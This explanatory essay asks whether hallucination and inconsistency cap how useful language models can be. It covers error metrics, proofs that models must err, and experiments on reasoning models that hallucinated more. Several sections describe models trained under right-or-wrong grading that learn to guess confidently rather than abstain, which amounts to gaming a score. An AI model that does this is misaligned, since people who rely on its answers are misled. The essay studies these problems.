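# Hallucination and unreliability as a possible ceiling on the usefulness of language models

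## What a ceiling on reliability would mean, and how errors are counted

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and write text and software. When developers connect them to tools such as a web browser or a database, they can also carry out tasks with many steps, and are then called agents. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, usually with nothing in the wording to show that it is false. Agents can also be inconsistent, completing a task one day and failing at it the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in which unreliability was the concern about AI that people raised most often.

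Whether such errors will keep getting rarer matters a good deal to timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a given level. Much of the dispute over timelines is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. In most accounts of how that happens, AI systems do long stretches of work with nobody checking each step. Some people think hallucination and unreliability put a ceiling on that kind of use. Others see error rates dropping with each generation of models.

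### Why a falsehood looks like a truth

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers have the model predict the next word across a huge body of writing and adjust it to predict better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this writing isn't labeled true or false. Large models rarely misspell because spelling follows consistent patterns. No pattern determines a stranger's birthday, but birthdays have a regular form, so the model can always produce a plausible date.

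Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's page. They asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told the model to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The model produced each wrong date by the same procedure and in the same format as it would have produced the right one, so a reader who did not already know the answer could not tell that the date was wrong.

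After pretraining, developers turn the raw predictor into an assistant through post-training. This relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and receives a reward based on a score. A reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Post-training could in principle also teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but how well it does so depends heavily on how wrong answers are scored.

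### Three claims about a ceiling

People who say unreliability will hold AI back can mean quite different things, and evidence for one claim often gets used to support another.

**The error floor.** On this view, there is a failure rate that larger models and more training cannot reduce. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, argues that fundamental limits and imperfect data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. The effect on a timeline depends on how high the floor is, so a proof that it is above zero is little help in forecasting dates unless the proof also establishes its height. Suppose a task has 500 steps, any error ruins it, and the agent cannot repair its mistakes. With one error per 100 steps, the agent finishes 0.7% of such tasks (0.99 to the power 500), and if that rate is a floor, no later model does better. A forecaster would then have to take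 long unsupervised work out of the timeline until somebody invented a different kind of system or a way to catch the errors from outside the model. With one error per 100,000 steps, the agent finishes 99.5% of the same tasks, and the floor hardly affects the timeline.

OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find, but argues that a model can abstain by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. This is correct but incomplete, since a model that abstained on everything would never hallucinate and nobody would use it. The floor that matters for timelines is the lowest error rate a model can reach while still completing its tasks.

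**Slow nines.** Each added nine of reliability cuts the failure rate tenfold, for example from 90% success to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%. The slow-nines claim is that errors keep falling, but each further nine takes so long that useful autonomy comes late. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla, called this the "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) put numbers on the idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The research organisation METR had found that the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months. Ord assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed is always equally likely to fail in the next stretch of a task. Success then falls exponentially with task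 length, and the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. For 99%, that is about one-seventieth, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would reach 99% only on tasks of under a minute. Its horizons would have to double about six times before it completed one-hour tasks at 99%, which Ord rounds to four years at METR's rate of growth. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) would require another tenfold growth in the horizon, or about two more years.

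These figures depend on the doubling time. If it were four months instead of seven, each added nine of reliability would take about 13 months. Ord has also stopped assuming a constant hazard rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on. This revision does not shorten the wait, because a declining rate makes the 99% horizon even shorter for a given 50% horizon. More of the failures happen near the start, where they also affect short tasks.

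If each additional nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) is slow to achieve, the timeline for language models to change work slips by years, and by different amounts for different kinds of work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent with 90% success and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Coding with a human reviewer can therefore change earlier than unattended work, which has to wait for higher reliability.

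In the **fast decline** case, errors fall with scale quickly enough that reliability never becomes the main constraint on AI, and a timeline can leave it out and depend on computing power, research progress and how fast firms adopt the technology. Errors can follow this trend even if some releases are worse than the ones before them. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, for example, hallucinated more than its predecessor on one of the company's tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, states the general direction in its title.

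Slow nines and fast decline overlap more than the labels suggest. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and METR expects higher success rates to do the same. Equal doubling times at every success rate seem to fit fast decline, but Ord's constant-hazard model also produces them, with the horizons for higher success rates trailing by a fixed number of years. Whether a four-year lag counts as a serious delay depends mostly on how soon one otherwise expects transformative AI.

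### Counting wrong answers

All three claims are about error rates, but "error rate" can mean several things. A comparison that OpenAI published in 2025, using a test of short factual questions called SimpleQA, shows how much the definition matters. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and its own comparison ran the models without web browsing. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures for two small reasoning models, and the last two are calculated from them.

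| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly (conditional hallucination rate) | 33% | 99% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |

The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions asked. The conditional hallucination rate divides wrong answers by only the questions the model answered wrongly or declined to answer, so abstaining lowers it. This rate is 26/(26 + 52), or 33%, for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75/(75 + 1), or 99%, for o4-mini. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini, the older model, slightly ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

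The two models differed mostly in how often they guessed. Accuracy barely changed while the error rate fell by 49 points, so a large part of o4-mini's error rate cannot have been a hard limit on models of this kind. The newer model was also right on a much larger share of the questions it attempted, so its abstentions were far from random. It still got more than half of those questions wrong.

The conditional rate is easy to misread because reports often call it the "hallucination rate". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses that name for it in a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, and includes partly correct answers in the denominator. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 81%, but it answered 39% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about half of all the questions. The conditional rate can also rank models in the opposite order from the error rate.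 A model that answers 95 questions in 100 correctly and guesses wrongly at the other five has an error rate of 5% and a conditional rate of 100%. Another that answers none correctly, abstains on 90 and gets ten wrong has a rate of 10% on both measures.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of right-or-wrong grading. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a 1-in-365 guess at someone's birthday. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers who train for high scores will get models that guess. If a wrong answer instead loses t points, guessing with confidence p beats abstaining only when p − t(1 − p) is above zero, or equivalently when p exceeds t/(1 + t). Jackson and colleagues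 set t at 1, so a guess has to be more likely right than wrong. Scored that way, the SimpleQA results are −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini.

A rule like that only helps if the model is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and averaging those gaps weighted by group size. For example, suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, and gives 40 at 50% confidence and gets 20 (50%) right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the weighted average is 9 points.

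Someone deciding which answers to check needs more than good calibration. A model that states 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong 30%. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. In their tests, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination improved on only one of their two benchmarks.

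### Counting repeated attempts

The measures so far score one attempt per question, so they don't show whether a model would succeed again. Pass@k and pass^k (read "pass hat k") use k attempts instead. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Pass@k suits a programmer with a good automatic test, who can keep the one attempt that works. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, because a shop needs its agent to handle the same request properly every time.

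An agent that succeeds 90% of the time, independently, on each of ten tasks has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A second agent that always completes nine of the tasks and never completes the tenth has the same single-attempt accuracy, but its pass@4 and pass^4 are both 90%. A business could give the second agent the nine tasks it always completes and leave the tenth to a person, but it would have to check all of the first agent's work.

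Real agents fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at *τ-bench*'s retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every attempt had had the same independent 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have completed some tasks nearly every time. METR found a similar mix in tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

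Newer models are still inconsistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work. On 48 tasks of one type, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 26 (a pass@3 of 54%), but on all three attempts on only 15 (a pass^3 of 31%). On 18 tasks of another type, there was no gap between the two measures because the model failed every attempt.

That last result bears on a finding by Rabanser and colleagues, who ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task and found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases. The finding is good evidence that users still cannot predict what an agent will do on a given run. It is much weaker evidence about how fast failures are falling, even though people could easily take it as support for slow nines. The researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy.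 Their outcome consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, so it equals 1 whether an agent always succeeds or always fails. If an agent goes from never completing a task to completing it 90% of the time, its failure rate falls from 100% to 10%, but its consistency also falls, from 1 to 0.64.

Nobody has good measurements of reliability at the higher nines, such as 99% or 99.9%. If an agent completes 300 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. Showing 99.9% reliability at the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks would distort the result. Broken tasks are common enough to be a concern. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*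 because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24.

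## Mathematical proofs that language models must make errors

Testing an agent on a few hundred tasks cannot show whether its error rate will level off at one in 1,000 or keep falling. A proof could settle that in principle, because it can cover models that nobody has built yet. Since 2023, researchers have published several proofs that language models must make errors, and academics and journalists have cited them as evidence that hallucination is permanent. How much these proofs matter for timelines depends on which models their assumptions cover and whether they quantify the errors.

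### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday and where. They made the setting as easy for the model as they could. Every statement in the training text is true, each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, and the world never changes. The model generates documents without prompts.

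The proof uses a method from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance that the next item from a source will be new as the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. This share is now usually called the singleton rate. If the training text has 1,000 statements about lunches, and 200 of them describe a lunch that appears nowhere else in the text, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will describe lunches that the training text never mentioned.

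A calibrated model has to reproduce that 20%. For text generation, calibration means that if the model produces certain statements with a given probability, those statements have the same probability, on average, in real text. A calibrated model therefore spends about a fifth of its output on lunches it has never seen. It has no way to tell which of them happened, and the lunches that didn't happen vastly outnumber the ones that did, so nearly all of that fifth is false. With 99% probability over training sets, the bound is

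hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The third term is negligible for lunches or article citations, which have an astronomical number of false variants. For birthdays it is not. With one right date and 364 wrong ones per person, it comes to 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the bound is close to useless.

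The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training text, which Kalai and Vempala call regularity. A looser version allows limited differences in likelihood. Regularity fails wherever there is a pattern to learn, even one as simple as a person eating the same lunch every day. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent facts of a kind that usually appears several times in the training text, such as the titles of books and articles. The theorem therefore does not explain invented references, which were among the most notorious hallucinations at the time. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity might explain them.

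Calibration alone cannot force a hallucination rate much higher than this bound. Kalai and Vempala describe an algorithm that memorizes the training facts and mixes in random unseen statements at the singleton rate. It would make a poor chatbot, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more often than the singleton rate.

More training text might not help much, because in many collections of data a roughly constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection gets. This share, the singleton rate, would then be a floor on the error rate, but only for a base model, which has been pretrained and not trained further. Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, because post-training can lower the hallucination rate, though it makes the model less well calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice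 questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

### Writing an answer and judging one

The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues extends this result to models that take prompts and can say "I don't know". It compares writing a correct answer with a task that sounds easier, which is looking at an answer and judging whether it is valid. The judging test is half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. If there are E possible errors, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is

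error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements that the judge accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

The proof is short enough to give in words. The judge can go wrong in two ways:

- It can accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/E. The model therefore produces these errors at least twice as often as they appear in the test.
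- It can reject a valid statement. The model gives each of these at most 1/E, so at most V/E in total, even if they are common in real text. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements as a whole the right total probability. Whatever the valid ones are missing must have gone to rejected errors.

Adding the two cases gives the theorem. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if there is a gap, scaling the accepted statements' probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions.

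If the training text has no information about someone's birthday, the judge can only toss a coin. Its misclassification rate is one half, and the bound on the model's error rate is close to 100%. To get a figure for birthdays in general, Kalai and colleagues go back to the singleton rate and prove that, with 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the number of wrong answers per question and N is the number of training examples. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The second term is 2/364, or 0.5 points, and the third is 1.5 points. A calibrated base model must then give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues leave out the small corrections and put it at 20%. They also prove that some calibrated model does about that well,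 with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example.

The errors behind the 20% figure are mostly about people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. A model could memorize the birthdays that appear once, and their number only indicates how many absent ones to expect. The figure also assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text, so the error rate would be lower for someone who asks mainly about celebrities and far higher for someone who asks about their neighbors.

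A judge might fail because it lacks information or because the model is a poor fit for the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered either 2 or 3 in each of ten separate trials. Models read text in fragments (here D, EEP, SEE and K), which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

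An older case is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Kalai and colleagues prove that any trigram model must get at least half of such completions wrong. Training cannot reduce the error below this level, but the limit stopped mattering once developers moved to models that use the whole sentence.

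### Why guessing survives post-training

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their separate explanation for why chatbots still hallucinate is right-or-wrong grading, under which a guess never scores worse than abstaining.

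Kalai and colleagues surveyed how ten popular benchmarks grade answers. Nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which an abstention may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't change much as long as the tests that developers compete on reward guesses.

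Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with confidence p then expects p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points from answering, which is above zero only if p is above 0.75. At 80% confidence it gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and at 70% it loses 0.2. The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above about 67% confidence. The version published in *Nature* the following year has the correct figure.

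Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used, but stating the confidence threshold for answering is less common. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often does better if the penalty is harsh, and one that rarely abstains does better if it is mild, so neither can be called better overall. A single model can do well at every threshold if the test states the penalty, because the model can adjust how often it abstains.

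The 2026 *Nature* paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether a scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The test used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer aiming for accuracy would leave it out. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, 3 or 9 points, the models scored better with the safeguard. With a stated penalty of zero, a variant that picked the better of the two answers also helped.

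This is decent evidence that scoring affects which safeguards look worthwhile. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from grading, and one result suggests that better grading would not be enough. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had answered nothing. Telling a model the scoring rules at test time doesn't make it good at judging what it knows. Training might, but this would need to be tested.

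### A truth built to contradict every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a broader conclusion by a different method. They define a language model as any computer program that takes text as input and always returns an answer, and the truth as a function that assigns one correct output to each possible input. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

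Their proof uses diagonalization, the method with which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in one direction and all the questions in the other, and fill in what each model answers. Then define the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
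|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth, by construction | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong about something. More training doesn't help, because the list has a separate row for each model at each stage of training. The argument works for any set of models that a program could list. One such set is the models whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, which Xu and colleagues say includes every existing language model. If the correct answer to question n is instead defined to differ from the answers of all of the first n models, each model is wrong infinitely often. The tenth model, for example, is wrong on question 10 and every question after it.

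The proof is valid, but the "truth" in it is a function constructed by looking up the models' outputs and choosing different ones, not a set of everyday facts like birthdays or capital cities. The same argument applies to any program that always returns an answer, including a booking system or a tax calculator, and nobody concludes from it that those are unreliable. Xu and colleagues also count any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, so even "I don't know" would normally count. They acknowledge separately that a model which never answers never hallucinates.

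Some of the examples are less artificial and involve problems that take too long to compute. A list of every string of 100 letters made up of As and Bs would have about 10³⁰ entries, which no model, person or computer could produce. A model that declined to try would not be saying anything false.

The theorem also gives no error rate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) made this objection precise in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question from number 21 onward wrong makes infinitely many errors, but a user would run into one about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues proved that, whatever the truth is and whatever users ask, there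 is a training method that brings the chance of a hallucination as close to zero as anyone likes, given enough correct training data.

That is a good rebuttal, but it is no more useful for forecasting than the theorem it answers. The proof trains the model by rote memorization, which needs exponentially more data as questions get longer. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, the formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no method can do much better unless it assumes something about how language works. Real models rely on regularities in language, which neither proof takes into account.

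### From "not zero" to "not low enough"

How much an error floor matters for timelines depends on how high it is. The singleton theorems quantify the floor only for calibrated base models recalling arbitrary facts. The diagonal argument covers far more models but doesn't quantify the floor. The products people use also differ from the models in the theorems because developers train them further, let them abstain and connect them to outside sources.

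**Further training** is the case that theorists have looked at most closely in 2026. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that within Kalai and Vempala's framework, giving up calibration is not enough to stop a model from hallucinating. They replace calibration with a simpler property, the probability that a model produces a statement that was not in its training data. Any model that produces such statements at all will almost certainly hallucinate. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false, because true statements are rare. If it concentrates its probability on a few, it has no basis for choosing the true ones. A larger training set does not help by itself if the model keeps producing new statements at the same rate.

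The resulting bound is far stronger than the singleton bound, which is a reason to doubt that it describes real models. If there is at most one fact for every million unseen statements, then, with 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of the new statements a model makes are false. But chatbots constantly write sentences that nobody has written before, and most of what they assert is true. The assumption that a model cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods must therefore fail for most of what they write. Kalai and Vempala had already given the simple counterexample 17 < 124,398, which may never have appeared in print but which anyone who understands numbers can see is true.

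Das and Srivastava found that hallucination closely tracked the rate of new statements, but they tested very simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and they counted an output as a hallucination if it did not look like a review. They also suggest that feedback on whether outputs are true could reduce hallucination even in a model that keeps producing new statements. Post-training can supply that kind of feedback.

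Errors are not inevitable if a model can abstain, but abstaining leaves some questions unanswered. The 2025 theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid response. A calibrated base model produces that response only about as often as the training text does, but post-training can make it much more frequent. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) examines the remaining trade-off between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing an answer to a large range of questions. It restates known results from computability theory and does not claim a new theorem.

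A similar trade-off appears in the theory of generation in the limit, in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) notes that for every countable collection of languages, some algorithm eventually stops making errors. Avoiding errors this way reduces breadth, roughly how much of the language the algorithm ever produces. The paper's own separation results, which rank collections by how much hallucination they require, apply to uncountable collections. None of this work establishes how many useful answers a real model would have to give up to reach a given error rate, which only measured rates of abstention can show.

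Xu and colleagues write that the diagonal theorem does not apply to models with **lookup tools**, such as a search engine or a database, that give them information about the truth beyond their training examples. They consider it an open question how well this works at scale. Tools also weaken the singleton argument, because a model that can consult a register of births doesn't need to have seen a birthday in training. Kalai and Vempala think that even a database built only from the training text could help, since it would catch errors that come from limited capacity. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) derives hallucination from the optimal use of limited memory. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess, and that looking things up doesn't help a model that miscounts letters.

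The proven minimum error rates are probably least relevant to the long unsupervised tasks at the center of the timelines dispute. An agent fixing a program or reconciling accounts mostly works from files it can open and results it can check, and depends relatively little on recalling a fact that appeared once in its training text. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make false statements about a document it has been given, because it could check each statement against the document and discard any that fail. Agents still make such mistakes, but the theorems give no minimum rate for them.

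## Experiments on why some reasoning models hallucinated more

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of publicly available facts about people, o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the earlier reasoning model o1. A limit that applied to every language model would not explain this increase. *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, a blog post from June 2025, notes that major news outlets covered the rise and that some people took it as a sign that AI progress had hit a wall.

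OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the models, gives the full results, which look less bleak. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures. The other two are calculated from them, assuming the model abstained on every remaining question.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Abstained | 37% | 8% | 16% |
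| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 75% | 64% | 43% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more correct claims as well as more false ones. The table is consistent with this: for every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Whether that made o3 a worse model depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, o3 leads by 12 points, but if a wrong answer loses a point and a right one gains a point, o1 leads by 31 to 26. On SimpleQA the gap in wrong answers was smaller (51% for o3 and 44% for o1), probably because o1 already attempted about nine in ten of those questions, which left o3 few more to attempt.

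Saying that the models made more claims describes the change but does not explain what caused it, and OpenAI wrote that the cause needed more research. The main possible causes are training that never rewards "I don't know", small models knowing less, and long reasoning that builds on an early mistake.

### Training that gives no credit for abstaining

Developers usually train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding, and reward only right answers. The argument that grading rewards guessing therefore applies to training too. Each lucky guess makes the model more likely to guess again, so it gradually stops abstaining.

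In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this on four small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on about 40,000 competition math problems, every one with an added instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, including math problems with essential information removed. One of these asked which number someone had erased from a row of consecutive integers, given only the average of the rest. A model with the usual training assumed that the row had 18 numbers and answered 37.

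After this training, all four models abstained less on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 8% of one set of word problems, down from 30%. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The same model abstained on 85% of the word problems, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 79%, up from zero with the usual training. The smallest model barely changed with 10% unanswerable problems and needed 30%. Accuracy on ordinary math problems mostly fell by five points or less, though three models lost seven to ten points on a set of 40 competition problems.

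This is good evidence that rewards can remove and restore abstention, but weaker evidence that the models learned to recognize what they don't know. The retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues did not test factual questions that have answers, so the model may have started refusing factual questions in general. PersonQA is harder because its questions have answers and the model has to judge whether it knows them.

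*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) tests giving models partial credit for saying "I don't know" when they are unsure. In its experiments, the size of the credit controlled a trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. A moderate credit cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can also keep the model answering and reward it for stating how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and trained it on

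reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one loses q². A model that states 90% confidence gets 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong.

Now suppose the answer's true chance of being right is p. The expected reward is p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The second term is a penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when q equals p. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 for stating 60% confidence and 0.20 for stating 100%. When the stated confidence is accurate, the expected reward is p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model is still rewarded for finding the best answer.

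A model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Here that earns 0, less than the 0.36 expected from the honest 60% answer. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, the honest answer would have an expected reward of about −0.07, so the deliberately wrong answer would score better.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed some of the necessary paragraphs. They compared their reward with the usual one, which depends only on whether the answer is right. In the table, a perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration gap of zero, and a discrimination of 0.50 is no better than chance.

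| | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration gap on the training task | 53 points | 37 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy on six other tests | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration gap on six other tests | 40 points | 46 points | 21 points |
| Discrimination on six other tests | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

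Both models learned to reason through the same task and reached nearly the same accuracy, so learning to reason did not by itself ruin calibration. The calibration reward did not make false answers rarer, though. The model trained with it still got 38% of the training questions wrong, but a user could discard its low-confidence answers. On unfamiliar tests, its confidence was off by 21 points on average, which makes it too inaccurate to rely on for unattended work.

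### Model size and long reasoning

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than o1 because smaller models have less world knowledge. This explains its lower accuracy, but not why it answered questions it lacked the knowledge for. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking-nano, a very small reasoning model, got only 11% of SimpleQA questions right, compared with 24% for o4-mini, but it got 31% wrong, compared with 75%. A model with little knowledge can still make relatively few errors if it abstains often enough.

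Long reasoning is a more serious candidate explanation. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that calculated the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, made three more errors of the same kind and used the results in its later steps. But a longer chain of reasoning also gives a model more chances to notice a mistake, so examples like this cannot show whether longer reasoning adds more errors than it corrects.

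In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted how often wrong answers came with reasoning that kept returning to the same flawed idea. On SimpleQA, this happened in 18% of the wrong answers from DeepMath-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, and in 6% of those from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had first learned from worked examples. So even in DeepMath-Zero, more than four-fifths of the wrong answers had some other cause. In some of the repetitive cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of space and never gave an answer, so these were not hallucinations.

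A better test is to vary the amount of reasoning in a single model. *HalluWorld* (2026) did this with a benchmark that checks a model's statements against a fully specified artificial world. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% with reasoning off and between 4.8% and 5.0% at every other reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to about 8% with it. Nearly all of Claude's increase came from questions about cause and effect, where its rate rose from 20% to as much as 27%.

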